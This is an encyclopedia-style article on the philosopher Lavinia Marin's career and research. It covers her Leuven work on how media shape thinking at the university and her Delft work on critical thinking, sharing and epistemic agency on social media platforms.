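# Lavinia Marin: from philosophy of education at KU Leuven to ethics of technology at TU Delft

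## Who is Lavinia Marin, and what posts and projects make up the career?

Lavinia Marin is a philosopher and assistant professor in the Ethics and Philosophy of Technology section at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Marin published philosophy in Bucharest and wrote a master's thesis for the universities of Uppsala and Göttingen before starting a doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium. The doctorate, completed in 2018, was in philosophy of education, the study of what education is, what it is for and what its practices do, and dealt with universities and their media. At Delft, Marin works in ethics of technology, the study of the moral questions that the design and use of technology raise, and has mainly researched social media platforms and ethics courses for engineers.

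### Bucharest and the master's thesis

One of Marin's earliest publications is *The appeal to expert opinion in contexts of political deliberation* (Marin, 2013), an article in the philosophy series of the *Annals of the University of Bucharest*. Marin asked how a non-specialist should judge an expert's opinion when it enters a political argument. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton had developed a practical procedure for laypeople to check an expert for bias. Marin objected that the procedure does not deal with group bias, a slant that a whole body of experts may share. A layperson could question one expert carefully, find no individual bias, and still adopt the group's slanted view. Marin took the notion of group bias from Bohman and Fischer, two writers on democracy and expertise, and proposed a revision of Walton's procedure to cover it. The worked example was medical expertise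 in the public debate on second-hand smoke.

Two book chapters with the University of Bucharest's press followed in 2014, according to *Delft University of Technology*, PhilPeople's directory page for the Delft philosophers. One treats rationality as a human value. The other, on the university and intellectual property, is about what kind of university the knowledge economy presupposes, and starts from the fashion for measuring and ranking universities. These publications don't establish whether Marin held a post in Bucharest, since the journal's page for the 2013 article gives no affiliation and an author doesn't have to work for a university to publish in its annals.

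Marin also wrote about the university in a master's thesis, signed in Bucharest on 1 September 2014 and submitted to the Euroculture programme at Uppsala and Göttingen. The thesis, *Criticising Humanities Today* (Marin, 2014), examined the Bologna Process, the reform through which European governments have aligned their systems of higher education since 1999. Marin argued that its architects assumed, often without saying so or reflecting on it, that a good life is an employee's life. They then called on the humanities, like every other discipline, to serve employability.

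The thesis depends on distinguishing criticism of the humanities from attacks on them. People have mocked scholars as useless since antiquity. In Plato's story, a servant laughs at Thales, who has fallen into a well while watching the stars. Marin argues that the servant did not want to abolish philosophy. Later the postmodernists attacked *Bildung*, the German ideal of forming the individual through culture, but that quarrel stayed among academics. Marin's working hypothesis was that Bologna differed from both because it came from outside academia and worked through institutions, so scholars could not answer it with the arguments they use on one another.

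To support this, Marin read the communiqués that education ministers issued between 1999 and 2012 and traced their use of five words: student, graduate, education, stakeholder and society. Marin asked who was being educated, a question taken from Aristotle's *Politics*, which distinguishes the good man, whose virtue is the same everywhere, from the good citizen, whose virtue varies with the city's constitution. The distinction matters in practice because politicians may have some right to ask for curriculum changes if universities form citizens who are to contribute to the common good, but that right is much harder to defend if universities educate free-thinking individuals. According to Marin, Bologna had replaced both figures with "the employable European citizen". A 2015 conference paper took up the same theme.

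### Leuven

Marin began the doctorate one month after signing the master's thesis. The entry *Lavinia Marin* on researchportal.be, the Flemish register of research, dates the project from 1 October 2014 to 16 May 2018. In the project, titled *From the Textual to the Digital University* in English, Marin asked which media, and which ways of using them, allow thinking to occur at a university. Marin published a short book on the same subject in 2021.

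Sources differ somewhat on how the project was funded. The Flemish register lists it under the university's own funds, a category that includes endowment, enrolment fees and gifts. In the acknowledgements to *On the possibility of a digital university*, Marin credits a grant from KU Leuven's research council, which fits that category, and one from the Fonds Wetenschappelijk Onderzoek, the public research funder of Flanders, which does not.

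Marin's closest colleagues in these years were Jan Masschelein and Maarten Simons, philosophers of education at Leuven's Laboratory for Education and Society. Their joint article, *Page, text and screen in the university* (Marin, Masschelein and Simons, 2017), is about the historian Ivan Illich's idea that techniques of the written page helped create the university. Masschelein and Simons later wrote the foreword to Marin's book.

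Marin continued to publish in Romania. *Schiță pentru o posibilă filosofie a digitalului* ("Outline of a possible philosophy of the digital"; Marin, 2016) appeared in Romanian in a Bucharest journal, with KU Leuven given as Marin's affiliation. The article describes a new style of explanation in which numerical models replace accounts of historical causes, and proposes a branch of philosophy to study the change. Other pieces for Romanian journals discussed structural realism in the philosophy of science, the political theorist Carl Schmitt, stupidity and the duty to think, and, in 2019, nostalgia for communism.

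Marin's tie to Leuven also outlasted the doctorate. The Flemish register lists Marin as a member of the research group Education and Society until 30 September 2018, and then of the larger unit Education, Culture and Society until 30 September 2022. Marin was already working at Delft for much of the second period, and the 2021 book lists both affiliations. Membership of a research unit can be unpaid, so the register entry does not show that Marin held two jobs.

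### Delft

It is uncertain when Marin started at TU Delft. The first firm date is 1 January 2020, when Marin's postdoctoral fellowship began, according to TU Delft's *Lavinia Marin receives LEaDing Fellowship*. The LEaDing Fellows programme belonged to Leiden University, Erasmus University Rotterdam, their two medical centres and TU Delft. It offered 90 recent PhD graduates from around the world two years of work at these institutions. On that timetable, Marin's fellowship would have run until the end of 2021. TU Delft dates the whole programme from January 2017 to May 2022.

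A popular remedy for misinformation is to teach critical thinking earlier and at every level of schooling, in the belief that a critical thinker will also be a critical user of social platforms. In the fellowship, Marin set out to examine that belief by asking whether people can think critically as easily online as offline. The second part of the project was about whether designers could build platforms that leave more room for critical thinking. If the online setting itself hampers critical thinking, more schooling will not be enough, and the setting has to change as well.

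Flusser Studies' undated author's note, *Lavinia Marin*, comes from this stage and describes Marin as a postdoctoral researcher who studies the conditions for critical thinking online and takes part in a Delft project on good practice in teaching ethics to engineers. Both lines of Marin's later work were therefore in place before the promotion to assistant professor. The date of that promotion is also missing from the chronology, but it was after January 2020 and no later than November 2025, when TU Delft's *People*, the section's staff list, included Marin among fifteen assistant professors.

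Marin still held the post in 2026. *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms* (Figueroa, Marin and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January with TU Delft as Marin's affiliation. In June, the profile *Lavinia Marin* on the website of 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of the four Dutch technical universities, gave the position as "Assistant professor". The profile also includes the labels "Alumnus" and "Full member", without explanation. "Alumnus" is poor evidence of a departure, since the same page lists a current post at Delft; it may refer to an earlier standing within the network. TU Delft's research portal still listed Marin in August 2026.

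TU Delft's staff profile, *Dr.ir. Lavinia Marin*, includes "ir.", the Dutch title for a university-trained engineer. Neither the Euroculture master's programme nor a doctorate in philosophy of education would normally lead to this title, and the profile does not name the degree behind it. If Marin has an engineering degree, it probably predates the master's thesis.

Marin's profile describes two lines of research. The first concerns epistemic agency, a person's capacity to steer their own inquiry, beliefs and handling of information, and how social media platforms would have to be designed to foster it in their users. The second concerns ethics education for engineers. Marin and the Delft philosopher Janna van Grunsven manage the third round of COMET, a project on ethics teaching for engineering and design students. Marin also leads a project on teaching materials with SURF, the Dutch universities'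 cooperative for information technology. Marin's courses include ones on creative and critical thinking, research design, and embedding societal values in research, and one that uses science fiction to question ideas of the post-human.

### ESDiT and the Delft Digital Ethics Centre

Much of Marin's research on social media is part of a larger Dutch research programme, Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT). The universities of Delft, Eindhoven, Twente, Utrecht, Leiden and Wageningen take part, along with Utrecht's university medical centre. Its subject is technology that unsettles social practices and the moral ideas people use to judge them. According to a correction notice in TU Delft's repository, the programme is funded through Gravitation, a Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science scheme for long-running research by groups of universities. ESDiT runs from 1 January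 2020 to 31 December 2029, according to the research portal, so it began on the same day as Marin's fellowship and has three years left.

Marin is a research fellow in ESDiT and one of about thirty participants on the portal's list. Marin's part of the programme is the epistemic agency of social media users. A 2022 paper is closer to the programme's general theme. In it, Herman Veluwenkamp, another ESDiT participant, wrote with Marianna Capasso, Jonne Maas and Marin about cases in which a new technology makes it unclear whether a moral concept still applies. Such cases sometimes call for conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of a concept. The four philosophers used three case studies to show that colleagues in the ethics of technology were already doing this without recognising it, and so were missing the chance to learn from one another's methods.

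Marin pursues the same research on social media as a member of the Delft Digital Ethics Centre at TU Delft. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology, is the centre's scientific director, according to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*. He also edits *Ethics and Information Technology*, where Marin has published several times.

### Collaborators and publications

Most of Marin's regular co-authors since leaving Leuven work in the same Delft section. Sabine Roeser, a full professor there, wrote with Marin on how social media distort the expression of emotion. Steffen Steinert co-wrote a paper with both of them on emotions and critical thinking online, and a 2025 chapter with Marin on large language models in ethics teaching. Samantha Copeland worked with Marin on self-trust as a condition of critical thinking. Van Grunsven, who manages COMET, is Marin's main partner in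 the work on engineering ethics and has also written with Marin on cancel culture among teenagers.

Two other coauthors, Cristina Voinea and Constantin Vică, come from outside the section. Voinea, now a senior research fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, received her doctorate from the University of Bucharest in 2019, according to the University of Oxford. Marin, Voinea and Vică compared social media platforms to slot machines and gave a moral explanation of COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy. Marin and Vică have also written together about rules and institutions on platforms.

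Marin has produced roughly fifty works. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, lists 52, though one entry is a correction and at least one chapter appears twice. TU Delft's repository also holds 52 records. An earlier version of the university's research portal page, *L. Marin*, listed 43 research outputs, three datasets and two prizes in April 2024.

The largest group is about misinformation, attention and emotion on social media, and about platforms as places where people try to find things out. A second group, on engineering ethics education, has grown since 2021 and includes two chapters in the *Routledge International Handbook of Engineering Ethics Education* (2025). The third, on lecturing, note-taking and the digital university, began during Marin's years at Leuven. Marin kept adding to it after moving to Delft, and the pandemic gave a new reason to do so when universities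 had to teach online.

Two papers from 2024 fall outside these groups. Copeland and Marin wrote about peer review in *Metaphilosophy*. They accept that it is in crisis, but object that the usual fixes don't change its role in academic careers, and ask instead how reform could improve philosophy as a discipline. In the other paper, Belén Liedo, van Grunsven and Marin discuss robots that assist in care. They extend the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe's framework for building the values of good care into the design of such robots. They add attention to emotional labour, which is the work of managing feelings that caring for someone demands, and to the danger that care arrangements with robots will exploit it.

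## What did the Leuven doctorate argue about the university and thinking?

In the doctoral thesis, Marin treated thinking as an event that may happen while people study, not as a skill they acquire or a result a university can measure. Because no arrangement of speech, text and screens can guarantee thinking, Marin looked for media and uses of the senses that make it possible at a university.

The practical question is whether a university can move online. If its media are incidental, everything essential could in principle move to a screen. But if lecturing or academic writing partly consists of using media in a certain way, new media will change these practices, and a fully digital university may be impossible. Marin calls this "the media question" in the 2021 book.

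What a university must preserve when it moves online depends on what one thinks it is for. On a functional view, universities produce knowledge and train people, and any institution that did this better could replace them. Marin instead adopts what Leuven colleagues call an educational approach, in which studying is worth doing for its own sake. On this approach, a university that moves online must preserve the experience of thinking while studying. A reader who values universities mainly for learning and qualifications could accept much of Marin's description and still reject the conclusions.

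### Illich and the readable page

The historical part of the argument comes from a lecture that Ivan Illich gave for the University of Bremen's twentieth anniversary. Illich observed that the first universities appeared in twelfth-century Europe at the same time as a kind of page that readers could take in at a glance. In their 2017 article, Marin and colleagues developed this observation by contrasting two ways of reading.

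In monasteries, reading was close to prayer. Scribes left no spaces between words, so most readers had to say a line aloud and hear it to understand it. They followed a book in order, as if on a pilgrimage, and listened to it obediently, which left them little room to doubt what it said. Scholastic readers read silently and could begin anywhere. Word spaces, paragraphs, chapter titles and tables of contents made this possible. Some of these devices were old (Irish scribes had separated words since the seventh century), but they were now combined in a new layout. Commentary moved from between the lines to the margins, and scribes numbered the arguments and marked objections and replies. A reader could find the objection to the third argument without working through the first two.

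According to Marin and colleagues, university masters developed the layout while preparing lectures, because it made a text easier to explain. Clearer pages allowed more complicated arguments, and students then needed a page in front of them to follow those arguments. The three authors propose that the text and the university helped to form each other, a relation Illich had left unclear.

Marin and colleagues describe the change as a profanation, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's word for returning something set apart as sacred to free common use. Monks treated the book as an authority to obey. Scholars found a new use for it, without destroying it, when they took arguments out of it, compared them with others and used them in public disputes. Marin and colleagues trace the university's critical thinking to this distance from the page.

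Illich feared that the culture of the page was ending. He was appalled when geneticists began to call DNA sequences "texts", since no one had written them and they had no meaning for a reader to interpret. He saw the same change in the screen, because its user searches, scrolls and obeys the functions of a system. He reported that when he introduced six learned readers to the computer's delete key, all were upset and two became sick.

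Marin and colleagues reply that Illich drew the wrong lesson from his own history. On his account, the university began by treating the book, the most authoritative object of its time, with a certain disrespect. The screen has since taken over that authority, they argue, so it is now the thing to profane. Marin and colleagues want teachers, who usually ask how to use the screen efficiently, to ask how it constrains thought and how a class could make it work against its own logic. They do not work through an example of such teaching.

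The history is the weakest part of this argument. Historians usually explain the rise of universities by political, religious and economic causes, as the authors acknowledge. They present Illich's account as a history of the senses that can stand beside the usual one. But the layout and the university appearing together is weak evidence that each shaped the other, and the dates are imprecise. The authors put the invention of the layout in the twelfth century, yet name Thomas Aquinas, who lived in the thirteenth, among the inventors. Marin's later description of lectures could be right even if universities arose for different reasons. But the claim that profanation has marked university study from the beginning and sets it apart from other kinds of education does depend on Illich.

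### Gestures, codes and how to look for thinking

Marin took the method from the media philosopher Vilém Flusser. Flusser held that people think in codes, such as images, the alphabet or digital images, and that each code encourages its own mode of consciousness. In his view, alphabetic writing favours step-by-step, critical thought because it runs in lines, while pictures favour what he called magical consciousness. Transcoding means carrying a message from one code into another. Flusser did this with his own essays, translating a text through German, Portuguese, English and French until he returned to the original language. Each language posed different difficulties, which forced him to clarify what he meant. Marin provisionally treated transcoding as a sign of thinking.

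Flusser's other contribution is the idea of a gesture, which he defined as a movement of the body, or of a tool attached to it, that causes cannot fully explain. A painter's brushstroke is a gesture because the painter means something by it and could have refrained. A sneeze is not, nor are the movements of a worker keeping up with a conveyor belt. Flusser held that all thinking takes shape in some gesture, so an observer can look for thinking in what people do with pens, voices and books.

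Marin wrote down striking gestures at lectures and collected others from histories and memoirs. To study academic writing, Marin interviewed eight current or former master's students at KU Leuven about how they had written their theses. They described breaking other people's texts into quotations and notes, arranging the pieces, and writing their own text in the gaps. One student cleared a table, laid out all the notes and sometimes looked at them without reading.

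Marin argues that there is no correct sample size for gestures, because a single gesture is enough to reveal its meaning, and that an interpretation should be judged by whether readers recognise it from their own lives. This is a fair defence of an account of what note-taking can mean. It does not establish how often students think in lectures, or whether they think more in a lecture hall than at a screen, and the case against existing online teaching needs some answer to those questions.

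### The lecture and mediatic displacement

Marin examined the role of each sense in the lecture and found that none dominates. The voice matters, but a lecturer does not have to be an orator. Kant had a weak voice and taught from other people's textbooks, yet his lectures were full. The lecturer also depends on signs that people are listening. Michel Foucault, speaking in Paris to an audience that sat in the dark and asked no questions, compared himself to an actor or an acrobat. Students' eyes move between the speaker, the board and the page. When the lecturer turns off the lights to show a film, students become spectators and stop writing.

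Marin gives note-taking the most attention and rejects the common explanation that students wrote because books were scarce. She objects that poor medieval students could attend separate dictation sessions, that the university in Paris forbade students to take down a lecturer's words, and that note-taking flourished after printing had made books easier to obtain. In her view, students show that they are following by taking notes, and their notes complete a gesture that the speaker can only begin. Her chronology is inconsistent, however. In one chapter, students start taking notes only after the invention of printing, while in the next, writing is a usual task from the thirteenth century.

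These observations lead to the central concept, mediatic displacement, which means using one medium to suspend the hold of another, back and forth, so that thinking can occur. Flusser did this with four languages, and a lecture does it with voice, page and hand. Suppose a lecturer begins with a printed passage. If students only read it, they would follow the author's order of ideas, but the lecturer stops to comment and they listen instead. They could get carried along by the voice too, as they might by a political speech, but they look away to a diagram on the board. Then they take notes, selecting and rewording what they have heard. When they return to the passage, they read it with a question in mind. They haven't stayed with any medium long enough to adopt its way of thinking, and their attention remains on the subject that all the media were presenting.

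Marin adds that this happens collectively. When a whole room attends to one problem, the shared attention draws in people who would never have chosen the subject, an effect that a student cannot reproduce by reading alone.

It is doubtful that ordinary lectures are like this. The most vivid evidence is the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's memoir of hearing Husserl, Scheler and Heidegger, in whose lectures, he wrote, one saw things "as if they had taken on bodily form". But a future philosopher listening to some of the most famous philosophers of the century is hardly a typical student. The book also quotes a student who, confused by a two-hour talk without slides, wrote "to pass the time". In *Asking more from the online university*, Marin (2022) concedes that standard lectures do not look like places for thinking, and that such moments need not be frequent. On this view, a lecture is valuable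 because such a moment could come.

That claim is more modest and more plausible, but it is hard to test. In the book, Marin says that thinking is present whenever a lecture functions as a lecture and does not lapse into a monologue or school teaching. A dull lecture therefore cannot count against the theory, because by this definition it was not really a lecture, but Marin makes no such exception for online teaching.

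### Two online courses

The thesis compared the lecture with two kinds of massive open online course (MOOC). One was the standard format of short videos, readings and quizzes. The other was the bMOOC, an experimental platform that researchers from KU Leuven and LUCA School of Arts had designed for art students. Marin enrolled in a MOOC and, in the book, also drew on published testimony and on interviews that Maria Ariko and Jing Sun had conducted for a master's thesis at Leuven.

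In the standard course, everything reaches the student through the screen. The videos tended either to absorb students, as a film does, or to lose their attention, so that they did housework while listening or played the lecture at double speed. Instructions on every page, a progress bar and the weekly release of material kept them moving in one direction. Marin therefore regards most of what they did as responses to instructions rather than gestures. Studying began when they broke the sequence by pausing a video, watching it again or taking notes on paper. But pausing only interrupts the video, without bringing in a second medium to work against it.

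The bMOOC was a network of images, videos and documents with no table of contents and no fixed end. Students explored it with one instruction for the week, such as annotating five pages of a book. They could contribute only by responding to someone else's upload with something of their own. In a standard course on philosophy and the First World War, by contrast, students posted the same pictures several times because they had not looked at one another's posts.

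Marin concluded in the thesis that people think in a MOOC by jointly building a "techno-image", Flusser's term for an image that technical devices produce from code. In the book, Marin puts more weight on what happened afterwards. The bMOOC became collective study only when the art students met in a classroom and had to explain the paths they had chosen.

Two formats provide limited evidence for conclusions about digital education. The bMOOC was small and its designers meant it to accompany a class, so it cannot show what a fully online version would achieve. Unlike a lecture, the standard MOOC serves strangers who study in their spare time, and their scattered attention may be due as much to those circumstances as to the screen.

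### Why the digital university is still to come

By the time the book appeared, the pandemic had become another case. Many students turned off their cameras in online lectures, so lecturers could no longer see them frown or hesitate while taking notes. The software displayed each speaker's name, which left students more exposed when they asked questions, and it let teachers mute students or move them between groups. Marin based this account on personal teaching experience, anecdotes and discussions with students in a Leuven seminar.

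Marin's thesis called the digital university a utopian project, and the summary of the book says that its promise "seems to remain utopian". Here "utopian" means not yet achieved rather than impossible. Academic writing already works on a computer, where students can easily cut up, rearrange and interlace texts, but collective study is still missing. If the text, the lecturer and the other students all appear on one screen, the class has nothing outside the screen to set against it, and switching it off ends the class.

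Marin gives two explanations without choosing between them. One is that universities have had centuries to learn how to play with paper and speech, while digital devices are new, so practice and better design should solve the problem. The other is that screens may not permit this kind of play at all, since a switched-off screen is only a black square. In that case, students will always need something besides the screen. Paper already serves that purpose for a student working at home, so the difficulty is greatest for a group that meets only online. Marin still ends the book by calling an online university a "genuine possibility", if its designers start from study practices.

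In *Students Re-Discovering the University*, Masschelein and Simons (2021) widened the concept. Someone reading a novel is carried along by the story. To study the novel, people annotate it, read it aloud and discuss it, and these other media put it at a distance. Masschelein and Simons add that students also have to move physically, leaving home for a place where something can hold their attention together. They contrast the student with the "screen worker", who is always available to send and receive messages. They expect the internet to become an essential opportunity for study, but they think access to it is not enough.

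Their evidence is that Leuven students crowded into silent reading rooms before the pandemic and missed campus teaching during it. They interpret this as a desire for study more than for company, though students might fill reading rooms for either reason. Both men had worked closely with Marin, so their use of the concept does not show that it has persuaded anyone outside the Leuven school of thought.

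In the 2022 article, Marin warns against judging online education by the emergency teaching of the pandemic, a caution that also applies to the book's account of videoconferencing. The article also shifts the emphasis from media to attention. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles distinguishes deep attention, which stays with one object, from hyper attention, which jumps between several. Marin suggests that university study needs a fluctuating form of deep attention that follows one topic through different media and into the student's own thoughts. Online students switch constantly, but often to email or a chat with friends, so a class needs protocols, or rules for the order and manner of its activities, as well as switching between media.

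One such protocol is used in the Labo, a Leuven course in which students walk fixed, arbitrary routes through a city such as Athens or Charleroi and record things like stray dogs, empty shops and graffiti. They may use their phones only to take pictures, and in the evening they map and discuss what they found. Another was used at a 2019 conference in Leuven. Instead of giving individual papers, the 70 to 80 participants split into eight groups, read one another's drafts in a booklet with wide margins for notes, and mapped the questions the drafts raised. Marin reports that participants said the format had made them think. But both groups met in person, so neither example shows that similar rules would work through a screen.

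For online teaching, Marin asks for applications designed for education, enough live sessions alongside recorded material, and teachers and students who take more risks by speaking spontaneously. The most concrete proposal is a separate study device that would not allow multitasking or switching between tabs. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which displacement depends on moving between media. The device would have to block email but let students move freely between a text, a voice and their notes, and Marin does not explain how. In the book, Marin had said that the concept needed an empirical form before anyone could experiment with it. The protocols partly provide this, but they include no method for telling whether a class that follows them is thinking.

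## Why does Marin think critical thinking is hard on social media?

Marin argues that people need suitable surroundings to think critically, and that social media platforms often fail to provide them. Someone who learned at school to check sources and weigh reasons may still scroll past a claim on a platform before checking it, stop noticing which claims matter, or pick up from other users a poor idea of what being critical means.

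This conflicts with the assumption Marin set out to test in the Delft fellowship, that people who think critically offline also do so online. In *Self-Trust and Critical Thinking Online*, Marin and Copeland (2022) find this assumption in European Union policy documents that recommend critical thinking as a defence against propaganda. Teachers already have reason to doubt it, because students who do well in critical thinking courses can still fail to use their skills in daily life. The usual response is to ask which skill or disposition did not last. In *Feeling and thinking on social media*, Steinert, Marin and Roeser (2022) instead ask which contexts let people use the skills they have.

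Marin had asked a similar question in Leuven about the media of the university. Two later papers extend that work to platforms by applying Flusser's ideas to the sharing of misinformation. A 2021 article on sharing relies mainly on Ludwig Wittgenstein and speech act theory.

### What sharing means

Many Twitter users say on their profiles that "retweets are not endorsements". Marin (2021), in *Sharing (mis) information on social networking sites*, takes this disclaimer seriously. Someone who posts that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election asserts it, but someone who shares another person's post saying so only points to it as worth attention, and may find it true, funny or outrageous. The philosopher Regina Rini calls the result "bent testimony". Sharers are happy to have asserted a story that proves accurate, but deny having asserted it when it causes trouble.

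Marin therefore doubts that the norms of testimony also govern sharing. On a question-and-answer site, everyone knows the purpose and users vote for good answers. Facebook and Twitter serve no single purpose, so each group develops its own norms. A group of art lovers will take a shared painting as a recommendation, while members of a group for funny memes will look for the joke. Much sharing works like gossip. People use it to find out who has the same values, and emotional or moralising posts do this better than plain facts. The companies have little reason to discourage it, because it keeps users connected and their business depends on connections.

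Since nobody can fix the norms in advance, Marin argues that users have a modest duty to make clear what they mean when they share something. One word, such as "funny", may be enough. Even people who share a conspiracy theory and say they believe it become answerable to others who ask for their reasons.

Later research supports the claim that the norms are unsettled. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How do we stop people from sharing misinformation?* describes interviews that Barnoy and colleagues held with Facebook users who had shared misleading messages and often gave the same excuses. It is less clear whether Marin's remedy would reduce the harm. A label shows who takes responsibility for a claim, but the claim still spreads, and readers may remember it without the label. In an experiment Marin mentions, Twitter briefly prompted users in 2020 to comment before retweeting. The company ended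 the experiment that December and reported that many of the added comments were single words of agreement. Such a comment could satisfy the duty Marin proposes, since it tells readers that the user endorses the post, but it does not show that the user has thought about it.

### Emotions and attention

Steinert and colleagues argue that critical thinkers need emotions, which challenges the common explanation that people think badly online because platforms make them emotional. This goes further than a 2020 chapter in which Marin and Roeser questioned the opposition between emotion and good deliberation and discussed what they called the "rationalistic bias" of social media design.

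Their reason is that critical thinking can change more than factual beliefs. Learning that it is not raining in Amsterdam doesn't change a person's self-image. But a pacifist who notices belligerent thoughts may have to revise a commitment that is part of who they are. So may a white person who believes that public institutions treat everyone alike and then hears otherwise from people of colour. The discomfort this causes is a sign that something they value is at stake, and a critical thinker examines it rather than dismissing whatever caused it. People also need compassion to take another person's experience seriously.

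The three philosophers therefore focus on affective scaffolding, the features of an environment that prompt, shape or sustain emotions. A wedding ring can deepen a feeling, and football fans keep up one another's excitement. In a classroom, a teacher can make it normal to be wrong, so that students feel safe enough to question their own views. Social media often reward users for treating political opponents as enemies, which makes such self-questioning harder. On this account, designers should ask which emotions a feature encourages and what users then do with them, because a calmer platform would not necessarily be better. Steinert and colleagues leave it to empirical research to determine whether critical thinking requires emotions or only benefits from them.

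Marin has also written several papers on attention. In *Digital slot machines*, Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024) argue that platforms capture attention as slot machines do, through irregularly timed rewards, and that emotionally triggering content adds to the distraction. They also argue that platforms encourage gut reactions that subvert critical thinking. Marin and several dozen others signed a 2026 manifesto that draws on Buddhist philosophy to propose an "ecology of attending" in place of the attention economy, according to PhilPeople.

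### Thinking critically inside a closed community

Other users are part of the surroundings too. Marin and Copeland use the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between an epistemic bubble, whose members don't hear some relevant voices, and an echo chamber, whose members learn to distrust outsiders. They object to the common hope that critical thinkers can reason their way out of either, because people learn from others what critical thinking is. Suppose someone with little training joins an anti-vaccination group whose members teach that a critical person distrusts anything a company or public institution has published. The newcomer then rejects sources by that rule without examining it, and feels critical.

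To leave such a group, a person must be able to judge its methods as well as its claims. Marin and Copeland argue that this requires self-trust, by which they mean confidence in one's own judgement that matches one's competence in a given field. They take the idea partly from Carolyn McLeod and Susan Sherwin, two bioethicists who studied patients living under oppression. Patients who rarely see others respect their choices have little chance to learn to trust their own judgement. Ordinary members of an echo chamber are in a similar position, because a few authorities decide what counts as evidence.

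Marin and Copeland therefore replace critical thinking, a trait of individuals, with "critical engagement", a property of interactions that build community members' self-trust. By this measure, an online community is good if its members could decide for themselves whether to stay. Their main example is Daryl Davis, who treated members of the Ku Klux Klan as capable reasoners when he talked with them and let them discover the contradictions in their own views. They also cite a study by Jonas Colliander in which users ignored a platform's warnings about false news but responded to critical comments from other users.

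The Colliander study is the better evidence for Marin and Copeland's view, since it concerns behaviour online. Davis's case is an anecdote, as they say, and he won people over largely in person. Self-trust also raises a difficulty, because a conspiracy group can make its members very confident. Marin and Copeland answer that such members mostly repeat the group's arguments and cannot defend them when questioned individually. That will be true of some, but others argue fluently, and a critic can show that their confidence exceeds their competence only by appealing to standards that the group rejects.

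### Epistemic agency and the moving environment

Marin (2022) gives her most systematic account in *How to Do Things with Information Online*. Philosophers had mostly studied harms such as misinformation or echo chambers one at a time, often after a design change had already affected millions of people. Marin wanted a way to judge a whole platform as an epistemic environment, meaning the technical and social surroundings in which people seek, receive and pass on information.

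The central concept is epistemic agency. Marin's "situated" definition of it is based on 4E cognition, the view in cognitive science that thinking depends on the body and surroundings as well as the brain. People have epistemic agency when they fit their behaviour to an environment in pursuit of goals such as knowledge, understanding or justified belief. They turn information into knowledge when they can connect it with other things they know and explain why it is so. Whether they can do this depends on their skills and on the environment's affordances, the possibilities for action it offers.

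Marin's objection to algorithmic personalisation follows from this definition. A good basketball player can do things with a ball that a beginner cannot imagine, because the ball has behaved in the same way through years of practice. If it changed shape in every game, nobody could become skilled with it. A personalised feed changes like that ball: a user clicks on one cat video and within minutes cats fill the feed. Because the feed keeps adjusting to predictions about its users, they have nothing stable to adapt to, even if everything in it is true. Marin accepts that a completely rigid environment would be just as bad, since users could not adapt their behaviour there either.

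Marin derives three requirements for a good environment partly from a debate about self-driving cars. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven hold that an automated system is under meaningful human control only if at least one person understands the situation and accepts moral responsibility for it. In 2016 a Tesla driver who relied too much on the car's autopilot died in a crash. Marin compares social media users to drivers who have taken their hands off the wheel without realising that they are still responsible for where they end up.

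- **A range of skilled actions.** Users should be able to do more than press a button. Someone who sees a false claim about vaccines can flag it, which takes one click and no skill, or write a reply with sources, which can take a great deal.
- **Epistemic sensitivity.** Users should be able to notice when a piece of information matters to what they believe. Marin models this on moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question. A platform may not be able to sharpen this sense, but it should not dull it, as constant drilling makes a construction worker stop hearing noise.
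- **Habits that do not undermine skills.** Skilled people act largely from habit, so a platform that trains bad habits can defeat good skills. A user may see a post that deserves thought while their thumb is already moving to the next one. Endless scrolling leaves people free to reflect but accustoms them to a speed at which they seldom do.

Marin concedes that current platforms can hardly meet all three requirements at once. This weakens the framework as a standard for regulators, who cannot reasonably demand what platforms can hardly do, but it can still be used to compare platforms. More awkwardly, Marin complains earlier in the article that philosophers detect harms only after they occur, but concedes near the end that nobody can evaluate a platform before people use it.

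Experiments on personalisation give mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change measurably. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 moved towards more conservative opinions on some issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts they had found through it.

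Neither experiment measured whether people became worse at evaluating information, so neither tests Marin's claim directly. The first does show that removing the algorithm can make a feed less reliable. The second suggests that personalisation can have a lasting effect on what users do, as one would expect from Marin's point about habits. Marin also notes that users can resist personalisation, for example by deliberately clicking on things they dislike.

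### The example of Twitter

Marin tried out the framework on Twitter, with these results:

| Requirement | Score | Main reason | Suggested changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled actions | Neutral | Users can comment and write threads, but frequent posting pays better than careful posting | A writing window that hides the rest of the page; ratings for insight or evidence |
| Epistemic sensitivity | Negative | Users get used to outrage and to claims that nobody has to justify | Rankings of users by reliability; a button that shows less visible tweets from strangers |
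| Habits | Neutral | Users can open a tweet on its own page, but scrolling and notifications distract them | One tweet per page; a suggested break after ten tweets; no retweeting without a comment |

Marin gives her fullest argument for the negative score. She writes that people were outraged when Trump first disregarded facts on Twitter, but later merely noticed that he was doing it again. Schools enforce standards of truth, so a pupil would not get away with telling a geography teacher that the earth is flat and that anyone who disagreed could unsubscribe, but Twitter users could ignore any request for reasons.

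The neutral score for habits is harder to defend. Marin attributes compulsive checking to the smartphone rather than to Twitter, but elsewhere in the article blames platforms for infinite scrolling, which Twitter also had. All three scores are Marin's own judgements, not based on a study of users. Marin concludes that people with strong skills can safely join, while those with unformed standards probably should not.

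The most ambitious proposal is to let users choose which qualities they value, such as truthfulness or unconventional thinking, and have tweets ranked by them. This would still be personalisation, but users would set the rule themselves and could predict its effects. But it would depend on users rating one another, and a closed community could rate its own members highly for truthfulness.

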